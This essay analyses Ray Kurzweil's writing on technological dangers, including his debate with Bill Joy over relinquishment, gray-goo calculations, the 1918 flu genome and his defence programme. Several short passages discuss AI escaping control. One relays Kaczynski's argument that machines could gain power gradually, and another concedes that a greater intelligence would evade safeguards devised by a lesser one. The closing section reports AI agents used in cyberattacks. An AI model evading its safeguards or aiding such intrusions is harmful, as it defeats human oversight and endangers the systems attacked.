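# Ray Kurzweil on the Dangers of AI, 2005 to 2024

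## Kurzweil's theory of accelerating technology and his dispute with Bill Joy

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and author who has predicted since the 1980s that machines will overtake human intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and its sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he forecasts that artificial intelligence will reach human level by 2029. He expects that by about 2045 people will have joined their brains to it, which he calls merger, and multiplied their intelligence many times over. He calls this second event the Singularity. He also believes that the technologies leading to it could destroy civilisation, but he has opposed most proposals to halt them.

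Kurzweil built his first computing device for a school science fair at the age of twelve and graduated from MIT in 1970, the year his father, a conductor, died of a heart attack at fifty-seven. The science writer Adam Becker (2025) reports in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter critical of Kurzweil's ideas, that this loss first led Kurzweil to think about how technology might defeat death. Kurzweil later invented a reading machine for the blind, early text-recognition software and several electronic synthesisers, and he holds the US National Medal of Technology. He joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012, after its co-founder Larry Page personally invited him. He was still there when the sequel came out, so for more than a decade he has written about the dangers of AI while working for one of the companies that build it.

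### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases all his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the idea that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2005 they were designing new computers on existing ones, which worked out many of the details, and automated factories did most of the assembly.

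Investment creates a second feedback loop. As computing becomes more useful, companies spend more on improving it, and the rate of growth rises. Kurzweil measures this by price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. By his figures, price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle and about one year by 2005.

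In Kurzweil's theory, no single technology improves exponentially forever. Each follows an S-curve, with slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then a levelling off as it nears its limits. He argues that the pressure to find a replacement grows as progress slows, and that the replacement is usually already in use in some niche. Engineers in the 1950s shrank vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and by then transistors were already being sold in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits built from molecules, probably carbon nanotubes.

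Kurzweil uses an analogy with gases to explain why people can predict the combined result of many projects even though nobody can predict the outcome of one. Nobody can calculate the path of a single molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics predict the temperature and pressure of the whole gas very reliably.

Kurzweil's theory relies on compounding. In a question-and-answer page on the 2005 book, he points out that a quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. At that rate, if a thousand dollars buys one unit of computing today, it will buy two units in one year, four in two years and 1,024 in ten. Over the next ten years, that amount will grow by another factor of 1,024. Because most of the growth comes at the end, Kurzweil thinks that people who project the recent pace forward in a straight line always expect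 too little.

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. In the sequel, Kurzweil reports that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had when the 2005 book appeared. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years, or one every sixteen months, which is the figure he now gives. Yearly doubling, the pace he described in 2005, would have produced a factor of about 260,000 over the same period.

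| Years elapsed | Growth if computing per dollar doubles every 12 months | Growth if it doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 times | about 180 times |
| 20 | about 1 million times | about 33,000 times |
| 30 | about 1 billion times | about 6 million times |

### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

To turn the curve into a date for human-level AI, Kurzweil estimated that reproducing the brain's functions would require between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, with an upper bound of 10¹⁹ for simulating every connection between neurons. On his chart of computing prices, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He brought that date forward to about 2020 because he expected specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet to speed up progress.

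Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware and to come largely from reverse engineering the brain. He predicted that brain scanners would improve exponentially, like other technologies, and that scientists would have working models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, which would require them to converse by text so well that judges could not tell them from people. He had named 2029 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he repeated the date in 2005 and 2024.

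Kurzweil used a separate calculation to date the Singularity to 2045. He reckoned that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second and that the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, a billion times that amount. One year's new machines would then perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, roughly the same as ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. This would double the world's stock of intelligence, which he considered too small a change to count as the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, he projected, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and one year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains.

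That last stretch is much steeper than anything before it. Rising from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which would require one doubling every eight months. Either way, the forecast depends on the second feedback loop continuing to shorten the doubling time, but his own later figures show it lengthening from twelve months to sixteen. At sixteen months, the same growth would take between twenty-seven and forty years, which would put the threshold at about 2060 or later. Kurzweil has still kept the 2045 date. The sequel describes the event more in terms of the individual, with people extending their minds millions of times over by connecting the brain's outer layers to computers in the cloud. He expects that connection to begin in the 2030s, some years after human-level AI arrives.

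### Whether the curve can continue

Becker's main objection is that exponential trends end. Kurzweil illustrates exponential growth with lily pads that double their coverage of a pond every few days, and Becker replies that the lilies stop when they have covered the pond. Stacking one S-curve on another does not solve this, because nothing guarantees that a new technology will arrive on time. His best example is the top speed of human travel. For thousands of years it was the speed of a galloping horse, then it rose with trains, cars, aircraft and rockets until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour in May 1969. No crew had gone faster when Becker wrote, more than half a century later. The next S-curve had not arrived, and neither have the nanotube computers that Kurzweil expected to replace silicon.

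Becker also cites evidence that chip progress has been getting harder all along. Economists at Stanford and MIT calculated in 2020 that the semiconductor industry needed eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going at the same rate. Becker reads this as diminishing returns, the opposite of what Kurzweil's law predicts. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineer who helped invent the current standard transistor design, told him that the cost per transistor had risen in the most recent generations. More computing also does not translate directly into more intelligence. A 2022 study by researchers at MIT and the University of Brasilia found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in weather prediction, protein folding, Go and chess.

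Kurzweil also argues that fundamental innovations, from the first cells to the World Wide Web, have arrived at an accelerating pace, and he supports this with lists of key events from fifteen sources. Becker thinks the lists reflect what people remember. Recent events seem more numerous and important than distant ones, so any list of milestones will cluster towards the present. Kurzweil's own list omits gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease. This criticism seems right, and it is a good reason to set aside the charts of cosmic history. The forecasts for 2029 and 2045 depend instead on the record of computing prices.

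Kurzweil has a better reply on computing prices. He accepts that silicon transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms, but he tracks calculations per dollar on whatever device does the job best. His series goes back to the 1880s, and it kept growing through the years in which Liu saw transistor costs start to rise. The eighteenfold increase in research effort also fits his theory better than Becker allows, since growing investment is one of its two feedback loops. However, it makes the trend look less like a law, because the trend lasts only as long as somebody supplies ever more researchers and money.

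Kurzweil's answer to the problem of diminishing returns is that machines will eventually do the research, and events have moved in his favour. Becker judged that if human-level intelligence requires something with the power of the human brain, it is a long way off. He also noted that no program could yet do everything the field's founders listed for their 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which included using language, forming abstractions and improving itself. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have helped to prove famous open conjectures in mathematics. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of the research there. AI has begun helping to build better AI, though people still direct the work and nobody knows how far this process will run before it also meets diminishing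 returns.

None of this happened the way Kurzweil described. He expected brain scanning to provide the software, but according to Becker, the best noninvasive scans of living brains in 2024 were hardly sharper than those of 2000. The breakthroughs came from new algorithms and enormous quantities of data, as Kurzweil himself says in the sequel. His record on specific predictions is mixed. He forecast in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. He also forecast that personal computers would match the brain by about 2020, but Becker puts ordinary machines at a hundredth of even Kurzweil's lowest estimate for the brain. In 2010 Kurzweil rated his own accuracy at 86 per cent, but some independent assessments were much lower.

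The 2029 date therefore looks much stronger at the end of 2026 than most of the arguments that produced it. The 2045 date does not, because it requires computing to grow faster than it ever has and a way to connect brains to machines. Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that safety concerns had put work on such connections behind his schedule.

### How Kurzweil came to write about danger

If every information technology grows more powerful and cheaper each year, so do its harmful uses. While writing *The Age of Intelligent Machines* in the mid-1980s, Kurzweil was already worried that people with ordinary laboratory skills and fairly common equipment could alter bacteria and viruses to create new diseases. He deliberately left the subject out of the book, later explaining that he did not want to turn on the radio one day and hear the perpetrators of a disaster credit him with the idea.

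Critics then complained, reasonably in his view, that the book dwelt on the benefits of technology and ignored the pitfalls. By the time he wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1997 and 1998, films such as *Outbreak* had made engineered or exotic plagues a common topic, and he felt free to discuss the dangers of technology as well as its benefits.

The new book dealt with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, which Kurzweil groups together as GNR. He includes strong AI, his term for AI at or above the human level, under robotics. All three fields carry what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

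In September 1998, with the manuscript just finished, Kurzweil debated the philosopher John Searle at a technology conference at Lake Tahoe about whether a machine could be conscious. Afterwards they continued the argument in the hotel bar with Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript and tried to interest him in consciousness, but Joy was more interested in whether the human race would survive.

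### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy answered in *Why the future doesn't need us*, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. He dates his unease to that meeting and writes that Kurzweil must have been understating the probability of a bad outcome. Joy was alarmed by much the same forecast of computing power that made Kurzweil hopeful. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to run into physical limits around 2010, but recent work on circuits made from single molecules had persuaded him that it could continue for another thirty years. He thought that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough to realise what Kurzweil described.

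Joy's argument begins with the possibility that the products of all three GNR technologies (engineered organisms, nanoscale robots and intelligent machines) could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a replicator that escapes can become many. With nanotechnology, Joy feared what specialists call gray goo, a mass of self-copying devices that consume the living world, perhaps after a simple laboratory accident.

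Joy argued that the danger was greater because the new technologies would be easier to obtain. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large facilities. With the new technologies, knowledge alone would be enough for individuals or small groups to do what only states had done before. Joy called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing GNR for profit, in steps that each looked sensible on their own.

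Joy had two further worries about AI. The first came from a passage in Kurzweil's book that turned out to be a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that machines could gain power without people deliberately handing it over. People might let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw merit in this reasoning. The second worry was competition from robots. The roboticist Hans Moravec had compared humans facing superior robots in a free market to the marsupials of South America, most of which died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north. Kurzweil's remedy was to merge with the machines, but Joy doubted that the result would still be human.

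Joy considered colonising space to escape these dangers, but objected that it would abandon most people and that the dangers might follow the rest. He also considered defensive shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. Such a system might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune disorder attacks the body, and Joy believed that shields against any of the three technologies would be at least as dangerous as the threats. That left relinquishment, which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

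Joy cited the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons as a precedent. The United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally, and international conventions banned them in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Joy admitted that GNR would be more difficult to police, because its commercial and military uses are hard to separate. Verification would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, some loss of privacy and commercial secrecy, and scientists willing to report their colleagues. The precedent is also weaker than Joy made it sound. Kurzweil points out that Soviet programmes were engineering pathogens in the 1980s, well after the 1972 ban.

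Some readers rejected the premise the two men shared. In a reply to the essay, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled the 1950s, when futurists promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. The comparison fits part of Joy's case. He thought machines able to assemble products molecule by molecule were likely within twenty years, and they had not appeared by 2020. The comparison fits AI much less well, given how the field has developed since.

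Kurzweil took the dangers more seriously than his reputation as an optimist would suggest. Organisers invited him and Joy to debate, with Joy presenting the dangers of new technology and Kurzweil its promise. But audiences often doubted that the dangers were real, and Kurzweil reports that he spent most of his time at these events defending Joy's view that they were feasible. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which is compatible with a probability of failure just under one half.

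Joy and Kurzweil were also closer on policy than the uproar implied. Many people thought Joy was calling for broad relinquishment, the abandonment of whole fields such as nanotechnology. He told Kurzweil that he had never meant this, and by 2005 he was a venture capitalist investing in nanotechnology for renewable energy. He wanted to ban self-replicating nanotechnology and to keep the genetic sequences of pathogens off the internet. Kurzweil supported both proposals, though with two exceptions to the ban. He calls such restrictions, which stop particular dangerous applications while the field continues, fine-grained relinquishment. He opposed broad relinquishment because he thought enforcing it would take a totalitarian state and drive research underground. The two men disagreed most about defence. Joy believed that nobody could build adequate shields in time, while Kurzweil wanted society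 to put far more effort into building them.

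## The 2005 chapter's dangers and its case against giving up technologies

In *The Deeply Intertwined Promise and Peril of GNR*, chapter 8 of his 2005 book (starting on page 391), Kurzweil answered Joy at length. Kurzweil (2000) had already argued, in a rebuttal for the magazine *Interactive Week*, that the new technologies were inevitable and that society should govern them through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The chapter supports this position with estimates of the dangers and sets out a programme for governments.

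Kurzweil begins with how easily people can find dangerous information. In March 2000 Nate Ciccolo, a fifteen-year-old, built a papier-mâché model of an atomic bomb for a school science project that was accurate enough to bring a visit from the FBI. He had no plutonium and did not want any, but he reported finding 563 web pages on bomb design. The publicity prompted an urgent effort to remove them, yet some were still easy to find when the book came out. Kurzweil compares removing information from the internet to sweeping back the ocean with a broom. A bomb-maker still needs plutonium, but Joy had warned that GNR requires no such rare ingredient, and Kurzweil agreed.

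### The chain of dangers

In the section that starts on page 400, Kurzweil goes through a long list of possible catastrophes and sets most of them aside. He thinks physicists are unlikely to start a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator by accident, just as nobody would build a hydrogen bomb by accident, but he still wants them to analyse the risk before they try new kinds of experiment. He expects technology to be able to deflect asteroids long before a large one arrives. He suggests that if the world is a simulation, its inhabitants can best avoid a shutdown by being interesting to whoever is watching.

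He takes nuclear war more seriously, as the first existential risk that people created. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis at between 33 and 50 per cent. Kurzweil is encouraged that the world then went forty years without using a nuclear weapon. But if Kennedy's estimate was even roughly right, that outcome depended a good deal on luck.

Kurzweil expects the dangers of GNR to arrive in sequence. Engineered viruses come first, because the knowledge and equipment to make them already existed in 2005. He cites the Dark Winter exercise, whose organisers estimated that the deliberate release of a known virus in three American cities could kill a million people. He also finds some reassurance in the SARS outbreak of 2003. Scientists sequenced that virus within thirty-one days, compared with fifteen years for HIV, and health authorities contained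 it with new tests and quarantine. He concludes that most natural viruses are grave but not existential threats, though a malicious designer could make something worse.

Kurzweil expected this "window of malicious opportunity" to close in the 2020s, when nanobots, robots too small to see, could destroy any virus in the body. Nanobots that copy themselves would then become the greater risk, since they would be stronger and faster than anything biological. Strong AI would eventually end that risk by outwitting rogue nanobots. The last and most serious danger would be strong AI that is unfriendly to humans.

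In this sequence, every technology that removes one danger brings the next. This supports Kurzweil's case against stopping, because a society that halted after biotechnology would remain exposed to engineered viruses indefinitely. Joy could have drawn the opposite lesson, since each new danger is worse than the one it replaces. Going forward is safer only if each period of exposure is short and people can manage the final danger. Kurzweil offers no fourth technology to protect against unfriendly AI, and he admits that his defence programme does not cover it, because a greater intelligence would get around safeguards devised by a lesser one.

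### The gray-goo calculation

Kurzweil illustrates the second danger by estimating how fast gray goo could consume the living world. Nanobots would be useful only in the trillions, so he thinks their makers would have to let them copy themselves. If the mechanism that stops the copying failed, the result would resemble cancer. In most designs, nanobots are built mainly from carbon, and living things would supply both the carbon and the energy.

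Kurzweil estimates that the world's biomass contains 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a single nanobot 10⁶, so the biomass has enough carbon for 10³⁹ nanobots. Starting from one nanobot, the population would reach that number after about 130 doublings, because 2¹³⁰ is roughly 1.4 × 10³⁹. At a hundred seconds per doubling, this would take 13,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

The figure of a hundred seconds comes from Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, who made the first detailed study of the problem. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) imagined a machine of about 70 million atoms with two tiny arms, each able to place about a million atoms a second. He also used a much lower figure for the carbon in living things than Kurzweil did, 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Kurzweil had taken a petroleum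 geochemist's estimate for all the organic carbon on Earth, about 14,000 times as much, and counted all of it as biomass.

| | Kurzweil's figures | Freitas's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon atoms available | 10⁴⁵ | about 5.5 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Atoms in one machine | 10⁶ | 7 × 10⁷ |
| Machines needed | 10³⁹ | about 8 × 10³² |
| Doublings from one machine | 130 | 109 |
| Time at 100 seconds per doubling | 3.6 hours | 3.0 hours |

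Kurzweil points out that the correction hardly changes the answer. An error of a factor of ten in the amount of carbon adds or removes only three or four doublings, or about five and a half minutes. The replication time matters much more because the total time is directly proportional to it. The fastest-growing bacteria take fifteen to twenty minutes to reproduce, around ten times as long as Freitas's machine. Freitas also noted that the nanobot designs of the time needed far more sulphur than living tissue contains, and that waiting for sulphur could slow replication by a factor of up to 41. At that rate, Kurzweil's 130 doublings would take six days.

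Kurzweil expected the destruction to take weeks in practice, even if the machines doubled in number every hundred seconds. A colony can grow only at its edge, where there is still material to consume, and very small machines cannot travel quickly. Freitas assumed they would drift on the wind at about ten metres per second, in which case they would cover the globe from a single starting point in roughly thirty days.

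Kurzweil then describes a two-stage attack that would get round this limit. The nanobots would first spread for several weeks while consuming only one carbon atom in every 10¹⁵. On Freitas's figure for the biosphere, that amounts to about a kilogram of machines scattered over the planet, which nobody would probably notice. On a signal, they would all start to multiply where they were, and fifty doublings, taking about ninety minutes, would complete the destruction. Kurzweil concludes that humanity would need a nanotechnological immune system in place everywhere before anybody could build such machines.

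Heat weakens this scenario considerably, and Kurzweil leaves it out of his calculation. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases energy, which Freitas put at about 100 megajoules per kilogram for foreseeable designs. According to a passage of his paper quoted in an online discussion, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, heat begins to limit the machines' growth once they together weigh 50 billion kilograms, only a thousandth of one per cent of the biomass. If the Earth's temperature is to stay at about 27°C, the last seventeen or so doublings take around seven months, instead of the twenty-eight minutes they would take at a hundred seconds each. Machines that worked faster would run hotter and be easier to find. Freitas judged that vigilant monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he had examined.

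Freitas also thought that machines able to eat every kind of living matter were highly unlikely to arise by accident because they would be so difficult to design. This answers Joy's fear of a simple laboratory mistake better than Kurzweil's main worry, which was deliberate attacks. Kurzweil accepts that manufacturers could build equipment that never produces a free-living replicator. But he expects armed forces to want replicators anyway, and he thinks a determined terrorist could defeat the safeguards.

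### The case against broad relinquishment

Because of these dangers, some people wanted to stop developing technology. Kaczynski wanted to renounce it altogether, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben argued in his book *Enough* that humanity already had as much as it needed. Kurzweil focuses more on broad relinquishment, and he gives most of his reasons for opposing it on pages 406 to 416.

Kurzweil's first objection to giving up technologies is that nobody can separate the fields of technology from one another. Engineers in electronics, medicine and energy will arrive at nanotechnology if they keep making things smaller, so there is no single project that a government could cancel. Kurzweil estimated that they were shrinking the key features of their devices about fourfold in each dimension every decade, through hundreds of small steps that are each harmless in themselves. He quotes Kaczynski,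 who had written that medicine cannot progress without chemistry, physics, computer science and the wealthy industrial economy that supports them. Both men believed that society could not keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, but Kaczynski thought the whole system should go, while Kurzweil thought the benefits justified keeping it.

This argument is convincing for nanotechnology, which has no clear boundary, but less so where a dangerous activity depends on something rare and easy to monitor, as bomb-making depends on plutonium.

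Kurzweil's claim about totalitarianism follows from the first objection. If banning one field means banning research in general, then only a worldwide state with complete control over its citizens could enforce the ban. He considers such a state intolerable, and also unlikely because the internet and mobile phones spread power away from governments. As evidence he cites the failed Soviet coup of 1991. He thinks a network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers did more to defeat it than Boris Yeltsin did by standing on a tank.

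Some of his own examples count against this claim. He complains that Greenpeace and other campaigners had held up Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, for at least five years, and that American regulators delay new medical treatments by five to ten years. Neither delay required a totalitarian state. Kurzweil could correctly reply that slowing one product in some countries is much easier than stopping a whole field everywhere. But many proposals for restraint are only for a delay, and his argument does not show that democracies cannot impose one.

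Kurzweil's better argument is that a ban could drive work underground. Responsible scientists would obey it while rogue states and terrorists carried on, leaving the most expertise with the people least fit to have it. The secret Soviet bioweapons programme shows that this can happen. A ban would also deprive defenders of the tools they need to develop vaccines and other protections.

However, Kurzweil's own theory of progress suggests that a secret programme would advance slowly. A small group working in hiding would lose most of the investment and shared tools that drive progress under his law of accelerating returns. It would also have less open research to copy and fewer suppliers. A ban would therefore hold back attackers as well as defenders, and whether it made the world safer would depend on which side it held back more. Kurzweil assumes that defenders gain more from open development,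 and his main evidence is the history of computer viruses.

Kurzweil also argues that delaying a technology harms the people it could help. He says a ban on biotechnology would mean telling millions of cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because somebody might misuse the same knowledge. He estimates that each year's delay in treating heart disease causes a million deaths in the United States alone. Vitamin A deficiency was blinding half a million children a year while Golden Rice was held back. He adds that two centuries earlier, life expectancy for women in Sweden, then the longest-lived country, was only about thirty-five, and that hardly anyone in 2005 would have chosen to go back.

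These harms are real, but Kurzweil does not calculate how they compare with an existential risk. About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2005, so a delay that causes a million deaths would still save more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the probability of human extinction by more than about one in 6,500. That threshold is small, and it would be smaller still if the calculation included people who might live in the future. The harms of delay therefore cannot settle the matter by themselves. Kurzweil also needs his argument that relinquishment would make catastrophe more likely, because in that case delay would not reduce the risk.

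Kurzweil is also wary of the precautionary principle, which he describes as a rule against taking an action with unknown consequences if some scientists see even a small risk of disaster. He agrees that society cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error. But he prefers the philosopher Max More's proactionary principle, which weighs the risks of inaction as well as action and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

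### What Kurzweil would give up

Kurzweil's first example of fine-grained relinquishment is a set of nanotechnology guidelines from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded with Christine Peterson. Under the guidelines, nobody should build artificial devices that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers should make replicating systems traceable, discourage evolution in them, and make replication depend on materials that do not occur in nature.

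Kurzweil's two exceptions to the ban, on page 411, are probes sent to explore other planetary systems and the nanotechnological immune system that would protect the Earth. Freitas told him that the immune system could work without replication if large factories, placed around the world in advance, could make defenders when needed. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but he expected that the defenders would have to replicate on the spot once AI was directing the attackers.

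On page 412 Kurzweil describes a safeguard that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the broadcast architecture. A nanobot built this way has to get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server each time it replicates, so the operators can halt replication by switching off the server. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle describe a related idea of Drexler's, in which engineers leave out one or more functions that a machine would need to replicate without help.

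Kurzweil expects such measures to prevent accidents but not sabotage. Someone could alter a nanobot to keep the instructions and pass them to its copies. Designers could encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but he points out that people had easily broken similar protections on music files. He concludes that every safeguard works only against opponents up to a certain level of skill.

He also accepts that "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums" may occasionally be necessary. His model is the pause in gene-splicing that ended with the 1975 Asilomar conference in California. The biologists Maxine Singer and Paul Berg had proposed that their colleagues stop using the technique until they had considered its safety, since somebody might transfer genes for poisons into common germs. By Kurzweil's account, the pause lasted ten months. The scientists then agreed on rules for containing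 modified organisms and ruled out certain experiments. Kurzweil writes that biologists had followed the rules strictly for thirty years without a reported accident.

This precedent matters because it is somewhat at odds with the rest of his argument. A whole profession voluntarily stopped promising work, under democratic governments, and the work did not continue in secret. Kurzweil can accept it because the pause was short and covered a single technique, and because the scientists knew what they wanted to settle before resuming. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work at the time and that there was little money in it yet. The same questions arose over the 2023 pause letter, which asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months.

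Kurzweil objected to one moratorium of this kind. Transplant surgeons had agreed to stop putting animal organs into people because they feared spreading dormant animal viruses, but he argued that patients were dying for lack of organs. He favoured a proposal by Martine Rothblatt, the head of the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, to replace the moratorium with an international authority that would approve herds of pathogen-free pigs. Kurzweil discloses in a note that he sat on the company's board.

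### The 1918 flu genome

Weeks after the book came out, Kurzweil applied fine-grained relinquishment to a real case. Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed some 50 million people in 1918, and the US Department of Health and Human Services had put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be 'un-published'* (2005) records that on 9 October he demanded its immediate removal. Eight days later, he and Joy argued for this in the *New York Times*.

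Kurzweil and Joy (2005), in *A recipe for destruction*, called publishing the genome "extremely foolish" and compared the genome to the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They thought it more dangerous than the plans for an atomic bomb, because a bomb needs scarce materials and might kill a million people in a city, while a virus does not need such materials and could kill tens of millions. Supporters of publication argued that the genome would help scientists detect and resist future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy answered that researchers could publish particular findings, such as the likely effect of a mutation, and share the complete sequence only with colleagues who gave assurances about security. They also called for international agreements on such publications and a new Manhattan Project to develop defences against viruses.

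The article shows that the two men could agree on a concrete restriction. It also fits badly with the argument Kurzweil had just made in his book that defenders controlled computer viruses because the necessary knowledge was widely available, and that restricting it would have made matters worse. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, noticed that Kurzweil favoured official secrecy for biological viruses and an open market for AI, although AI was the greater danger.

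Treating software and pathogens differently is partly defensible. Engineers can repair a software flaw soon after it becomes public, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly, so publishing the details of a pathogen helps attackers for much longer. Kurzweil and Joy also wanted qualified researchers to keep their access. But then openness favours the defence only in some fields, and someone has to decide which. Kurzweil and Joy conceded that trying to withdraw the genome was like gathering horses back into the barn. When Kurzweil put the article on his website in December 2020, he wrote in a new introduction that the issue was just as important as it had been fifteen years earlier.

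### The defence programme

Kurzweil's most urgent recommendation in the book is to fund defences. He had testified before Congress in favour of spending tens of billions of dollars a year on them, which was less than 1 per cent of the American economy. He wanted most of the money to go to antiviral medicines, because biotechnology was the danger already present. He preferred general methods to a separate treatment for each disease, since there would be no time to develop a new treatment after an attack. His leading candidate was RNA interference, which blocks chosen genes and which he hoped would work against almost any infection. He wanted spending on defences against nanobots to grow as molecular manufacturing came closer.

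The programme on pages 422 to 424 also includes a stronger World Health Organization and random, confidential blood testing around the world to catch new diseases early. Kurzweil wants regulators to approve medical defences faster, pointing out that scientists trying to stop a terrorist must submit their work to the Food and Drug Administration, while the terrorist does not. He also thinks society would be less vulnerable if it relied less on large, concentrated targets such as cities, power stations and fuel tankers.

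The programme also covers policing. Kurzweil accepts that governments may need to act against terrorists before they strike. He expects intelligence agencies to use the most powerful technology available, including reconnaissance devices the size of dust particles. Once people have software running in their bodies and brains, he thinks the authorities will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He recognises that governments could abuse these powers and asks for oversight by judges and legislators.

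This is hard to reconcile with his main objection to relinquishment, which is that enforcing broad bans would require a totalitarian state. A government that can read the software in its citizens' brains would have a power that no twentieth-century dictatorship had. Kurzweil does not explain precisely how society would keep that power in check, beyond proposing a "middle road" between preventing catastrophe and preserving liberty. If the dangers are as widespread as he believes, both broad bans and his alternative require intrusive surveillance.

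On page 417 Kurzweil answers Joy's objection that a nanotechnological immune system might turn on the biosphere. He replies that nobody would choose to live without an immune system, even though people suffer from autoimmune diseases. The comparison is not very reassuring, because natural immune systems developed over hundreds of millions of years and the failure of one kills a single animal. The failure of a planetary system could kill everyone, and Kurzweil himself says that society cannot rely on trial and error with such risks.

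The programme aims to keep defences one or more steps ahead of the threats, or "no more than a quick step behind". Being a quick step behind may be enough against computer viruses or ordinary epidemics, but it would not be enough against the two-stage attack in Kurzweil's own gray-goo scenario.

### The computer-virus analogy after twenty years

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up is the response to computer viruses, which, like gray goo, are artificial and copy themselves. When the first ones appeared, people feared that more sophisticated versions would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded to each new virus and developed methods for recognising new ones early. In 2005, Kurzweil described the problem as mostly a nuisance that cost a small fraction of what computers were worth. He adds that the software industry achieved this with almost no regulation.

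He considers the objection that computer viruses seldom kill anyone. He replies that some could, because hospitals, aircraft and emergency call centres depend on software. To the extent that viruses are not lethal, he thinks the analogy becomes stronger, because most people who write them would not release them if they expected to cause deaths, and society would fight a lethal threat much harder than a nuisance.

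Covid-19 has since tested the second half of this reply. As Kurzweil predicted, the world responded more seriously than it does to computer viruses. Governments and companies made an enormous effort, and the first vaccines were in use within a year of the virus's appearance. But the disease spread faster than the defences against it, and more than seven million people died, by the official count.

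Attackers have also gained much better tools in the field from which he took the analogy. Criminals and state-sponsored groups now break into computer systems using AI agents, programs that can carry out long series of actions on their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how the attackers combine cheap, openly available AI models with software that security professionals had written to test their own defences. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an incident at the European Commission.

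Much of the NCSC's assessment supports Kurzweil. It found no new kinds of weakness in these attacks and judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents' searches are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. The defensive knowledge was available to anyone, as Kurzweil said it should be.

But organisations had not applied it. The agents are fast, thorough and cheap to run, so they can find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Kurzweil treats defence mainly as a matter of invention, in which researchers must develop protections before a threat spreads. The attacks of 2026 succeeded largely because people had not used protections they already had. More research spending would not solve that problem, which depends on the habits and budgets of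 thousands of organisations.

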